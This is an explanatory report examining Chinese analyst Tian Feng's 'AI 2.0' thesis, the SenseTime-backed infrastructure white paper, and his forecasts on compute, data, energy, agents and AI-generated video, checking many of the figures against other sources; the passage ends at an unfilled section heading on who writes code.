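# Tian Feng on large models, AGI and "AI 2.0" in China

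## Who is Tian Feng, and what does he mean by "AI 2.0"?

Tian Feng (田丰) is a Chinese industry analyst who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for companies, officials and the general press. According to CUHK's *Mr. Feng TIAN*, a speaker's profile at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, he was the founding dean of two corporate research institutes, one at Alibaba Cloud and one at the AI company SenseTime. He also co-directed a centre on computational law and AI ethics at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and had published 11 books, with titles such as "New Infrastructure" and "Cloud Strategy". (A sociologist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has the same name.)

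He had left SenseTime by 19 February 2025, when CGTN's *Grok 3 reveals China-U.S. AI divide, says expert* (2025) introduced him as the institute's former dean. In *田丰:马斯克未来启示,“十五五”AI新趋势与新动能*, his written answers to an unnamed Global 500 company from January 2026, he signs as head of the Kuaisi Manxiang institute (快思慢想研究院), whose name means roughly "think fast, think slow".

Tian worked out his main argument at SenseTime. Tang Xiaoou, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, founded the company with his team in 2014, according to the university. It started in computer vision, software that interprets images. By 2023 it was selling its own large AI models and access to SenseCore, a computing platform on which customers could train and run their own models. SenseTime (2023) reported that SenseCore had more than 40 core clients that May, over ten of them for large models.

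### The argument of the white paper

Tian's fullest statement of "AI 2.0" is a white paper he wrote with five others around the turn of 2024. It uses several terms that recur in everything he has published since. A large model (大模型), usually called a foundation model in English, is a neural network that learns from very large data sets and that developers then adapt to many tasks. Generative AI produces text, images, video or code. Both need a lot of compute (算力), or processing capacity, for training, which builds the model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can do, though definitions vary and the white paper doesn't give one.

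*新一代人工智能基础设施白皮书* ("White Paper on New-Generation AI Infrastructure"), by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, treats 2023 as a turning point. Before then, they write, AI worked as a "classifier" that analysed data and made predictions by finding patterns or following rules. A system that marks a card payment as suspicious is an example. Large models turned AI into a "generator", which learns from data how people compose things and then composes something itself.

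The next step matters most economically. Under AI 1.0, developers built a small model for each setting, using data from that setting. This worked well enough for common needs, but as firms turned to rarer, more scattered ones, every job needed new data and specialist labour, costs rose and accuracy fell. Under AI 2.0, a supplier trains one base model, at great expense, and refines it with human feedback. Customers then adapt it by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on their own data, or simply by writing better instructions for it.

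Few firms can afford to train a base model, so the last link in the chain is Model as a Service (MaaS), which lets firms rent trained models and the tools for adapting them through a cloud platform. This spreads AI to ordinary businesses that could never have paid for their own AI team.

In one of the white paper's case studies, Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, trained SenseTime's language model further on its own data and industry labels to produce a model for marketing. Within a few months, more than 7,000 Weibo influencers had used it to write 690,000 pieces of advertising copy for over 90,000 products, without anyone having to build separate models for cosmetics and kitchenware. Wang and colleagues' argument depends on the difference in cost between this approach and the older one, but they never give both costs for the same job. In another case, a training company cut the cost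 of recording lessons by 80% with a digital lecturer, but the comparison is with live human teaching, not older AI. The closest they come to comparing new AI with old is on accuracy. An unnamed consumer-finance company reported that its large-model customer service understood 91% of requests correctly, a marked improvement on traditional AI.

Their figure for the failure of AI 1.0 is also weaker than it looks. They write that AI had reached only 4% of traditional industries because small models suited few situations and cost so much. They footnote many of their market figures to research firms such as Gartner and IDC, but give no source for this one. They also don't define it, and it could be a share of companies, business processes or spending. Without a definition, it can't be compared with the IDC survey they cite elsewhere, in which 24% of Chinese companies had already put money into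 generative AI about a year after ChatGPT's release. The 4% is best read as an industry insider's impression that the earlier wave had disappointed. That impression is plausible, and it came from people whose company had spent years selling the earlier technology.

The distinction is also loose because it mixes what a model puts out ("generator") with how developers build it ("one base model for many tasks"). Only the second makes AI cheaper to spread, and a reusable base model need not be a generator. In 2021 SenseTime and its academic partners released INTERN, a general vision model that, as CUHK explains, they meant to generalise better and need less data. INTERN was an attempt at a reusable base model for recognising things, two years before the supposed watershed. So 2023 marks when generative products caught the attention of business, though the engineering idea is older.

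### Three waves

The white paper's preface predicts three "waves" of change, in knowledge work, in software and in computing.

Wang and colleagues compare the effect of large models on knowledge work to that of printing. Bi Sheng invented movable clay type in eleventh-century China, and Gutenberg cast his in lead four centuries later. According to the white paper, movable type reproduced knowledge 118 times faster than copying by hand. Europe had about 30,000 books before Gutenberg and more than nine million by 1500, figures they take from Bill Gates's *The Road Ahead*. They argue that large models do something similar for finding, learning and connecting knowledge, because one model spans many disciplines and languages.

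They report, without naming a study, that working with a large model cuts the time people spend reading scientific papers by 40% and searching for knowledge by 20%. Those savings would be welcome, but they are far smaller than the factor of 118 in the printing analogy. The authors call them only a starting point, one year after ChatGPT. Printing is also different because a press reproduces an existing text, whereas a language model composes a new one, which may be wrong.

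The idea of a second wave is based on a pattern in the history of software, in which each major renewal has produced a new dominant platform. First came Windows, then Apple's App Store, and now perhaps "GPTs", the custom versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in November 2023. On this view, users start with the language model, which calls up other programs as needed. An agent (智能体), an AI system that uses software tools to plan and carry out a task in several steps, is the developed form of the same idea. The authors' main example is SenseTime's coding assistant Raccoon, which they say raises developers' efficiency by more than half and writes 80% of the code. They add that the world's best programming language ought to be Chinese, which makes sense if a programmer need only describe in ordinary words what a program should do.

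Computing is the third wave, and the other two depend on it. The argument starts from the scaling law, the observation that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), data and compute grow. Developers therefore want exponentially more compute, while regions build data centres at a roughly linear pace. Wang and colleagues expect the shortage to force savings in chips, clusters and model design until compute becomes a cheap utility like water or electricity. The "war of a hundred models" among Chinese developers would then settle into a division of labour, with some firms supplying base models and others adapting them. In the closing chapter, they even call free AI services the industry's end state.

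They support this with historical precedents: electricity prices fell for a century, mobile and cloud prices fell for twenty years, and use rose sharply each time. These precedents are good evidence that people use far more of something when it becomes cheap, but weaker evidence that AI compute must follow the same curve, which depends on chips, energy and data. Tian later added the world model to the scheme. It learns how physical surroundings behave so that it can predict the effects of actions. In 2026, Tian presented it as a way for AI to learn gravity and friction directly instead of inferring them from text.

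### Other people's AI 2.0

Tian's group did not coin the phrase. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former president of Zhejiang University, published "Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0" in 2016 in *Engineering*, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He argued that the internet, sensors and big data had tied people, machines and the physical world together, and that AI would have to draw on all of it. He set out several lines of research, including crowd intelligence, in which many people solve problems together online, and systems that combine human and machine judgement. The Chinese government took up the same lines in its 2017 national AI plan. Pan and the white paper both stress data, people working alongside machines and AI's relevance to the whole economy, but Pan's scheme does not include large generative models.

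The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, used "AI 2.0" in a sense much closer to the white paper's. He drew the same contrast, in which a foundation model with knowledge across many fields replaces a collection of single-purpose models. He too had a company to promote, since he used the term in March 2023 to announce a new venture, which became the model developer 01.AI.

Lee had predicted the spread of AI through traditional industries before, with earlier technology. In a September 2019 speech reported by his investment firm, Sinovation Ventures (2019), he said that AI would run through every trade like a new electricity, and that an "AI+ era" was about to bring traditional industries a technological revolution. If the 4% figure is even roughly right, that revolution had hardly begun four years later. According to the white paper, the promise was sound but the method was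 wrong, because nobody could afford a separate model for each job. That explanation is reasonable, and it means that any faster spread has to come entirely from cheaper adaptation, since there was already enthusiasm for AI in factories and banks.

SenseTime argued for infrastructure before it argued for large models. In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, co-founder Yang Fan told a technology summit that the next stage of AI needed larger, more efficient and cheaper infrastructure, according to SenseTime (2022). By June 2023 the company's publicity spoke of "embracing the AI 2.0 era". The white paper joined the two arguments, so that the new era became a reason to buy the infrastructure SenseTime had already built.

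### Who wrote the white paper, and who gained from it

The writing group had six members. Wang Yue and Zhou Caihong came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, and Cheng Daning came from the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other three, Liu Liang, Yang Yan and Tian, worked at SenseTime's institute. A five-member steering committee above them included two SenseTime co-founders. The document opens with a quotation from Yang Fan and closes with one from the chief executive, Xu Li, and the three contact addresses on the last page all belong to SenseTime staff. The public research institutes gave the document credibility, but it is largely a company publication.

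The company benefits from the fourth chapter, where Wang and colleagues name SenseTime a market leader. They devised what they call the industry's first evaluation system for AI infrastructure and used it to give twelve vendors marks out of ten on each of twelve indicators. SenseTime beat the average on every indicator and got full marks on four: market response, market understanding, product strategy and engineering. The text discusses no other vendor's result, though its survey of the market includes Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The weights are given only as "high" or "medium", so outsiders can't recompute the ranking.

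Three of the four perfect scores are also for things that are hard to measure. "Market understanding", for example, covers how well a vendor understands what buyers need and how readily customers accept its ideas. Only engineering, which includes training efficiency and stability, could in principle be tested. The indicator for revenue and paying customers, which could be checked against audited accounts, did not get a perfect score.

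In line with this, the advice to readers is that companies should use this scoring system to reassess their suppliers, and that start-ups should consider renting compute instead of building their own. SenseTime had a good deal of compute to rent out. It had put 5.6 billion yuan into the first phase of its Shanghai computing centre alone, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SenseTime eyes explosive GAI growth* (2024).

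The conflict of interest makes the ranking almost worthless as evidence. It also weakens the advice to rent, which may suit many start-ups but needs a cost comparison from someone with no machines to rent out. The case studies are weaker too, since supplier and customer both had reason to report success, and so is the 4% figure, since a low number for AI 1.0 makes the new product look more necessary.

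Other claims can be checked without relying on SenseTime. Anyone can confirm that one language model can translate, summarise and write code, which is the technical core of the AI 2.0 argument. Raccoon can be retested on HumanEval, a public set of short programming problems. The white paper reports that it scored 71% at the first attempt, against 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The market forecasts come from Gartner, IDC and McKinsey, and can be compared with later results.

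Tian's later writing is some evidence that he sincerely believes low prices spread AI, though not that he is right. He kept making the argument after leaving SenseTime, and his new example did nothing for his old employer's sales. It was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that gives its models away. In *AI tech hub shifts East*, Tian (2025) counts affordable, easy tools among the "new quality productive forces", the official Chinese term for growth through innovation, and describes grandparents recommending DeepSeek because it is free. He is careless with numbers there, claiming that "billions of ordinary citizens" have mastered the tool but putting China's generative-AI users at 250 million one paragraph later.

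## What does he say limits large models, and do his figures hold up?

Wang and colleagues derive their forecast of cheap computing from a shortage in which demand grows exponentially and supply grows linearly. That shortage depends on how fast demand and supply actually grow.

### Demand and supply

They write that the compute AI models needed doubled every 21.3 months in the field's early decades, then every 5.7 months after 2010, with deep learning. By 2023, they write, the compute needed for large models was doubling every one to two months. They credit a report from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. That report, *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), does give 21.3 and 5.7 months, but it gives 9.9 months for large-scale models since 2015.

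A doubling every two months would mean 64 times as much compute after a year, and a doubling every month 4,096 times as much. Elsewhere, the white paper gives a 150,000-fold increase in demand over four years, or a doubling every 2.8 months. Actual growth has been slower than all these rates. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute used for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

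Supply has not been linear either, at least worldwide. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Epoch AI reports. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). "Linear" does fit the Chinese forecast that Wang and colleagues cite from the research firm IDC. It has China adding 154 exaflops of AI computing capacity in 2023 and then an average of 176 a year until 2027. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.)

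Demand for AI compute and the supply of chips are therefore both growing exponentially, but demand is growing faster. Developers have been able to expand faster than chip production because they started with a small share of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Once the top labs hold most of it, Epoch AI argues, they can grow only about as fast as total production, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The white paper was right that demand would strain supply, but wrong about how quickly.

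### The curve that crosses US GDP

Wang and colleagues reproduce a graph from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to show where rising costs lead. They present it as a prediction that, if computing prices don't change, the cost of a cutting-edge model will exceed US GDP sometime between June and November 2026.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, drew that curve to argue that it could not continue. They took the trend from 2012 onwards, in which the compute for the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, and priced it at Google's cloud rates. If the trend held, a single training run would cost $13.25 billion by May 2023, as much as the whole search for the Higgs boson, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Nobody would pay that, so they expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest. The two months in the white paper come from different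 assumptions about prices. June is the date if prices stay flat, and November is the date if a dollar buys twice as much compute every four years.

The trend did break. If it had held, the largest model would have cost $3.5 billion in October 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI released five months later, cost about $78 million to train, according to an estimate that the computer scientist Li Guojie repeats in *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology* (2025). Vipra and Myers West say the full cost, including trial runs, was probably more than $100 million, which is still far below the trend.

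The misreading barely weakens the white paper's argument, because Wang and colleagues conclude, much as Lohn and Musser do, that progress will have to come from better hardware and more efficient methods. Both groups also name training costs, chip supply and data traffic between chips as obstacles.

Wang and colleagues' figure for the size of GPT-4 is almost certainly wrong. They write, without citing a source, that it has about 500 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which would be 87.5 trillion. OpenAI gave no figure when it released the model. Wang and colleagues also write that GPT-4 used 20,000 to 30,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about a month and GPT-3 used 1,024 for 34 days, which would mean GPT-4 took 17 to 26 times as much compute. Training compute rises with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a model 500 times larger could have been trained on at most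 about a twentieth of the text used for GPT-3. Some designs use only part of the network for each word, but GPT-4 would have had to leave about 95% of its network idle to train on as much text as GPT-3.

### Why a large cluster yields less than it should

Wang and colleagues are more convincing about what happens inside a data centre. They stress that a large cluster is not the same as a large amount of usable compute. Engineers split the training of a big model across thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results to update the same model, and one congested link can hold up all the rest. For models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, this communication can take up to 50% of training time, a figure they take from a Chinese business newspaper. In that worst case, 1,000 chips do the work of 500.

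Distance between machines makes the problem worse. Li explains that the delay in each exchange usually has to stay within milliseconds, so developers train on machines within a kilometre or two of each other. Several small, distant data centres may therefore be unable to replace a big one.

Periodically saving checkpoints, copies of the model from which training can restart after a failure, also takes time. In the white paper's example, a storage system that writes 15 gigabytes a second takes 2.5 minutes to save one checkpoint of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. That amounts to 2,250 gigabytes, or almost 13 bytes per parameter. The parameters alone, at the usual two bytes each, would take only 23 seconds. But a usable checkpoint also needs a more precise copy of each parameter and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for it, which bring the total to 12–14 bytes per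 parameter. The example is sound, though Wang and colleagues describe the checkpoint as holding only the parameters.

The figures don't include how often engineers save checkpoints. If the chips stop for each save, hourly checkpoints would take an hour a day, or about 4% of the run. Saving less often would take less time, but each failure would destroy more work.

Failures are common during training. In the white paper, Wang and colleagues give the example of Meta's language model OPT, whose training should have taken 33 days on 1,000 A100s but took 90. The run had 112 failures, mostly in hardware, and engineers had to restart it by hand 35 times. They cite a technology news site for these figures, not Meta. They also call the model "OPT-17B", but its training time is so close to GPT-3's that it suggests they dropped a digit from 175B.

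These figures work out to one failure every 19 hours. With hourly checkpoints, each failure would lose half an hour of work on average, or under 3% of the run in total. But the run lost 57 days, about 12 hours per failure. Lost work and checkpoint writing explain only a small part of that, so the rest probably went on finding faults, replacing parts and other delays. This supports the white paper's call for clusters that automatically detect a faulty machine, isolate it and resume training.

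Many chips sit idle. Li reports that computing centres that mainly serve companies generally use only 10–15% of their capacity, even during a shortage. Using their spare capacity would relieve the shortage sooner than building more centres.

### Memory and electricity

In his January 2026 answers, Tian names compute, energy and training data as bottlenecks. He gives precise figures for all three but cites no sources.

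He writes that processing speed grows about 60% a year, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from memory, grows only 10%. Processors therefore spend 60% of their time waiting. Engineers call this the memory wall. At those rates, the ratio of processing speed to memory bandwidth grows by 45% a year, so a processor that started with the two in balance would be idle 60% of the time after two and a half years and 80% after a little more than four.

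Recent experience doesn't fit such a rapid decline. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Memory often limits how fast a language model runs, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters repeatedly as it produces text. If this limit were tightening as fast as Tian believes, capacity should have grown more slowly than compute. Better software may explain some of the gain, but that would mean software can partly offset the memory limit.

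He also writes that each generation of advanced chips costs 30% more to make, while the gain in performance has shrunk from 40% at the 7-nanometre generation to 15% at 2 nanometres. On these figures, the newest generation delivers 12% less performance per unit of manufacturing cost than the one before. But Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Manufacturing is only part of a chip's price, and designers also gain speed in other ways, such as by using less precise numbers.

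Tian expects AI to use 10% of the world's electricity by 2030 if current trends continue. The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so 10% would be a constant draw of about 340 gigawatts. In July 2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's usage, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If it was drawing 40 gigawatts, the industry would have to add 300 one-gigawatt data centres by 2030. Companies can build one in about two years, but the largest today are only approaching a gigawatt. Tian's figure looks much too high, though AI's share is rising.

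Two of his other energy figures are misleading. The "65% green energy gap" is 100% minus the 35% he expects renewables to supply. It is a shortfall only if the goal is to run AI entirely on renewables, since other power stations can supply the rest. He also says cooling takes 40% of a data centre's energy, although the typical ratio of total power to computing power has fallen to 1.4. At that ratio, everything except computing takes 29% of the total (0.4/1.4), so cooling can't take 40%. He may have divided by the energy used for computing instead of the total.

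### Did the text run out?

Tian writes that demand for high-quality training data grows 200% a year while the supply of text that developers can lawfully use grows 15%, "creating a widening 13:1 supply-demand gap". The 13 comes from dividing 200 by 15, which compares two growth rates and doesn't measure how much data is missing. Growth of 200% means that demand triples each year, while supply is multiplied by 1.15, so the ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.6-fold a year. If supply and demand started equal, the ratio would take between two and three years to reach 13 to 1.

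His growth rates are fairly close to published ones. In a paper first posted in 2022 and later revised, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues of Epoch AI found that training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year and assumed that the stock of web text grows by 0–10%. But the date when text runs out also depends on the initial stock. *Will we run out of data?* (2024), their summary of the revised work, put the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The largest datasets then held around 10 trillion. At 2.4-fold growth a year, they would grow thirtyfold and reach that stock in just under four years, in 2028. The summary gave a range of 2026 to 2032.

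The white paper gives an earlier date, with Wang and colleagues citing Epoch AI and expecting models to have learned all the high-quality text in human history by 2026. Fortune (2024) also gives 2026 as the forecast in Epoch's 2022 paper, but Villalobos and colleagues, who wrote that paper, say the forecast was 2024. They revised it within two years, after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than collections of books and papers, and that models can benefit from training on the same text several times. The estimates also cover only public text, which is far less than everything people have written.

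Progress has not slowed so far. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into a single capabilities index, and in November 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Models of the older type had gained 6 points a year. The change came with reasoning models, which do more computation on a problem before they answer. In January 2025, Li wrote that the scaling law might have reached its ceiling, and he cited the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's view that usable new data was nearly exhausted. They may have been right about training on ever more text. The recent gains don't prove that text is still plentiful, because developers found another way to turn compute into ability.

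The shortage also matters less for the spread of AI through ordinary industries, which is Tian's main theme. Li cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that 50 well-designed examples can be enough to teach a system a job such as spotting defects in a factory. A manufacturer adapting an already trained model needs good records of its own products rather than trillions of words of text.

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which AI generates. Tian says it makes up more than 35% of training sets but performs 42% worse than real data on critical tasks. He doesn't name the tasks, and a single average hides the main difference between them, which is whether software can check the answers. In mathematics and programming it can, so developers can discard wrong answers, and Villalobos and colleagues found reliable gains in these fields in 2024. Elsewhere a model may learn another model's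 mistakes. Li compares the danger to mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

### Would his remedies work?

Tian recommends chiplets and computing in memory to address the memory wall. Chiplets are small chips that manufacturers join in one package to place more processing and memory close together. This makes it easier to move data within a package, but the thousands of packages in a cluster still have to exchange results. Computing in memory does the arithmetic where the chip stores the numbers, which Tian says cuts the energy spent on moving data by more than 90%. If moving data took half of a chip's energy, the total would fall by about 45%, which is valuable but much less than 90%. Many of these designs use analogue signals, which are less precise, and Li notes that models trained on more text need more precision.

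Tian's most ambitious proposal is to move data centres into orbit, where he expects the cold of space to cool them and sunlight to power them. The sunlight is a real advantage. He says it is 30% stronger than on the ground and available around the clock, and that a solar panel in orbit produces seven to ten times as much power. These figures are consistent if a panel on the ground averages 13–19% of its peak output, which is plausible given night and clouds.

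Cooling is much harder than he suggests. On Earth, air or water carries heat away from the chips. A spacecraft is surrounded by vacuum, so its heat can leave only as infrared radiation from its surface. A surface at 27°C radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre, however cold the space around it. Cooling a one-gigawatt data centre at that temperature would therefore require launching more than a square kilometre of panels that radiate from both sides.

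He also claims that moving to orbit could make computing 100 times cheaper, a 99% cut. Vipra and Myers West priced a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips at $300,000–400,000 in 2023. The server draws about 10 kilowatts. Four years of electricity would cost about $49,000 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, using Tian's own ratio for cooling and other overheads. Free power and cooling would therefore save roughly an eighth of the combined cost of the server and electricity, before the cost of the launch. Tian repeats Elon Musk's condition that launches fall to $100 a kilogram, but even free launches wouldn't make the chips cheaper. Training would also need the satellites to act as one tightly connected cluster, so orbit might be better suited to running finished models.

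Tian expects data from video and sensors to feed world models. He follows Musk, whose companies can draw on posts from X and video from Tesla cars. Tian says X gets trillions of posts a day, but even one trillion would be more than 120 for every person on Earth. Video is a more convincing source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the video on the web is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens and the images to 300 trillion, compared with 510 trillion for the unfiltered text of the indexed web. Using all of it would roughly quadruple the supply, enough for less than two years of growth at the historical rate. Cars can record far more, but much of it is ordinary driving. Li points out that self-driving systems lack footage of extreme weather and unusual roads, which is scarce however many cars are recording.

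## Where does he expect AI to go, and how have his forecasts fared?

Tian expects AI to spread in spite of these shortages, because he thinks its price will keep falling.

### From expensive to free

Wang and colleagues ended the white paper with an economic forecast. Better models and chips would cut the cost of AI, demand would then grow faster than prices fell, and the new business would become worth far more than the computing behind it. At that point, AI services would become free. They expected engineers to keep lowering the cost of computing over the following three years. They thought cheaper inference mattered most for China because it has so many users.

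The claim about demand is easy to believe. If a shop pays 5 yuan for a model to answer a customer's question, that might be worth it to sell a refrigerator, but not a lipstick. At 0.05 yuan, the shop can afford to answer every customer. Demand outpaces the fall in price only if the shop then answers more than a hundred times as many questions, which would raise its total bill.

Yang Pan describes something similar in 虎嗅's *2026上半场的共识与非共识* (2026), the text of a talk from that August. He argues that models such as DeepSeek have opened a hundredfold gap in cost, which makes once unaffordable uses practical and enlarges the market. Revenue figures are consistent with this. In *追问洋流的方向* (2026), a speech at Peking University, An Xiaopeng put the revenue of the American developer Anthropic at $400 million in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and said its annual recurring revenue had passed $60 billion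 by June 2026. The last figure is a yearly rate rather than revenue earned over a full year, so it isn't quite comparable with the others, but customers are clearly spending far more.

They are also clearly paying, which counts against the idea that AI will end up free. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but every answer from a model uses chips and electricity. A free service therefore needs someone else to pay, such as advertisers, other customers or the state, and Wang and colleagues don't say who would. Electricity, their own precedent, became cheaper for a century, yet households still get a bill. Free basic assistants alongside paid heavy use would fit the evidence better.

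By 2026 Tian was making the milder claim that AI applications will create 100 times as much value as their computing costs. This could come true at almost any price of computing, and it does not specify who keeps the value. Yang thinks that once the technology is cheap, trust, reputation, live data and results are the scarce things. A company could then give away the model and charge for those.

The white paper also relies on a Gartner forecast that more than 80% of companies would use generative AI models or applications by 2026, up from under 5% in early 2023. A company with one chatbot in one department would count, so the forecast could come true without AI spreading through whole industries.

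### What two customers reported

The white paper's case studies are more concrete. Weibo's marketing assistant was meant for influencers who knew their subject but not how to sell, and for merchants who had goods but no audience and found marketing agencies too expensive. It chooses products, writes copy, makes videos and answers customers' questions. Wang and colleagues report that the 7,000 influencers published an average of more than 5,800 pieces a day and adopted 95% of the copy the assistant wrote.

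These figures are consistent. At 5,800 a day, 690,000 pieces would take about four months, and each influencer would have produced roughly 100, or a little under one a day. That looks like regular use. But advertising copy is meant to sell things, and the case study gives no figures for sales, clicks or returns. The 690,000 pieces covered 90,000 products, an average of seven or eight each. These may have reached different kinds of buyer, or just shown the same readers more advertisements that they ignored.

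Zhonggong Education, a vocational training company with more than 5,000 full-time teachers, had its best teachers give the core lessons online while local staff taught students in person. Online teaching took up time the best teachers needed to develop courses, and the company risked losing them altogether. It worked with SenseTime to build a digital teacher called Xiaolu ("little deer"), modelled on the methods and style of good human teachers. More than 70,000 students signed up for the first AI course within a month. Wang and colleagues write that the course offered two to three times the content and learning efficiency of an ordinary classroom course.

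The 80% saving on recording costs is believable because a digital teacher needs no studio or camera, but recording is only one part of the course, and the case study doesn't give the total cost. The claim about learning is much weaker. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they measured efficiency, and they may simply have counted the extra content again. Exam results would have been a better measure. Enrolment isn't good evidence of learning either, since students may have come for the price, the publicity or the novelty.

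Cases like these can show that a product works well enough for people to use, and roughly how much they use it. They can't show how much of the result the AI caused, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. They also can't show what a typical customer should expect, because suppliers choose which customers to write about. Weibo could have given the assistant to a random half of the influencers who wanted it and compared their sales with the other half's. Zhonggong could have given the same exam to students taught by Xiaolu and students taught by human teachers.

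A more ordinary case in the white paper comes closer to a test. Zhengtong, a financial technology company, tried out a system that answers questions from company documents, and it found the right material for more than 90% of 150 test items. Another company could repeat the test, but with so few items, chance alone could move the result by about five percentage points either way, and finding a document is only part of helping a customer.

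### Agents that restock the shelves

In his forecasts for 2030, Tian moves from AI that helps one company to agents that do business between companies. Large internet firms would run general-purpose agents, which would pass work to specialised ones in fields such as law, medicine and advertising. Each agent's share of the income would depend on how many tokens it used (the word fragments by which suppliers commonly charge).

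He gives restocking as an example of this "value network". Company A's agent uses up stock, which triggers company B's supply-chain agent to send more, and customers of brand C are happier because the goods are available. (In the English version of his answers, the trigger is the tokens that company A's research agent consumes. That makes less sense, since an agent can use a great many tokens without emptying a shelf.)

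Companies have automated simple restocking for decades, with software that places an order when stock falls below a set level. Agents would be more useful when something unexpected happens. If B had run out, A's agent could look for another supplier, compare delivery dates and decide whether a substitute would do. The agent would need an accurate stock count, permission to spend money and a way to pay for this. Tian tells companies to begin by connecting all their data in one model of the business, with clear definitions of customers, orders and assets. That helps with the stock count and gives A's agent reliable information about A, but not about B.

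Payment between agents is harder. Zhao Deli, chief scientist at the research institute DAMO Academy, pointed out in a panel discussion (智东西, *WAIC五位首席科学家交锋*, 2026) that existing payment systems are built around people and that it is unclear how one agent should pay another. He also thought people were overestimating how independently agents could work inside companies.

Tian treats tokens as carriers of value and would judge the health of the network by how quickly they create value. But tokens measure how much work a model does, not how useful that work is. If agents share income by token use, a long-winded agent earns more than a concise one for the same order.

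This is also hard to reconcile with his next forecast, that customers will pay by result. They would give a cloud platform a goal, such as lowering supply-chain costs, and the platform would assemble an agent to achieve it. The fee for a customer-service agent would depend on how much customer satisfaction rose, and the fee for a marketing agent would be a share of the gain from turning more visitors into buyers. The two schemes can coexist if the customer pays the platform by result and the platform pays its suppliers by the token. The platform would then risk paying for a lot of computing that achieves nothing.

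Measuring the result is difficult too. Suppose 100,000 people visit an online shop in a month and 2% of them buy something. The shop brings in a marketing agent, and the next month 2.4% buy, or 400 more orders. If a holiday would have brought half of those orders anyway, the shop is paying commission on 200 sales the agent didn't cause. The shop needs a comparison group, just as Weibo did. Payment by result suits goals that companies can count quickly. It would work much less well for another of Tian's examples, a hospital's own model for spotting pancreatic cancer in scans, because it may take years to learn which patients the model missed.

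Part of the forecast is already coming true. In November 2026 ByteDance was testing a personal assistant, Xiaodou, by invitation, and Tencent had tested one called Xiaowei inside WeChat, according to 钛媒体's *从聊天助手到主动Agent，字节和腾讯再次走上对立面*. Yang also sees agents spreading from programmers to other office workers and replacing the browser as the way into other software. This is close to the white paper's prediction that language models would be the hub directing other programs.

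The start-ups that Tian expects to supply the specialised agents are finding it harder to raise money. 钛媒体's *Agent的坠落，只用了一个夏天*, from August 2026, describes Chinese investors who had stopped looking at agent companies, a year after some of those companies had raised money without a product or revenue. Investors' moods change quickly, so this is weak evidence about how useful agents will be in 2030.

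Tian offers even less evidence for trade between agents. His one existing example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose users, he writes, are seeing a first network of value form between agents. An says a developer built it in an hour and that within three months it had come as far as the leading open-source projects had in 30 years. This shows that many people wanted an agent, but not that their agents were buying and selling.

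### Devices and video

Tian expects 90% of connected devices in the leading countries to contain AI chips and agents by 2030. He has in mind smart pens that record handwriting, glasses that recognise what the wearer is looking at, and a small audio device from OpenAI that sits behind the ear. But most connected devices are more mundane, such as electricity meters, light bulbs and temperature sensors. Many of them don't need an agent, because they can send their readings to a computer that has one.

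The date is also a problem. If devices last ten years on average and the total number stays the same, only half of the devices in use at the end of 2030 would have an AI chip, even if factories put one in every new device from the start of 2026. The forecast is more plausible if it refers to new devices, but Tian doesn't say so. The forecast also depends on very cheap chips, which is hard to reconcile with his own figures for rising manufacturing costs.

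He forecasts that by 2030 AI will make 70% of the video on the internet and produce hour-long films almost as coherent as human work. He bases this partly on cost. He writes that in 2025 AI made product videos for online shops at less than a hundredth of the usual cost, social media marketing at less than a fiftieth, and brand films at less than a thirtieth.

Those ratios probably leave out the cost of checking. In 雷锋网's *对话商汤林达华* (2026), SenseTime's chief scientist, Lin Dahua, says customers could use about 70% of the designs from the company's newest image model without major changes, and that a poster with one wrong character is waste paper. If generating a product video costs 1% of the old budget and paying someone to check it costs another 5%, the saving is about 17-fold rather than 100-fold, which is still enough to change the industry.

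Whether AI reaches 70% depends on what Tian is counting. A share of uploads would be much easier to reach than a share of viewing time, because cheap production could soon fill the internet with AI clips that hardly anyone watches.

### Who writes the code?

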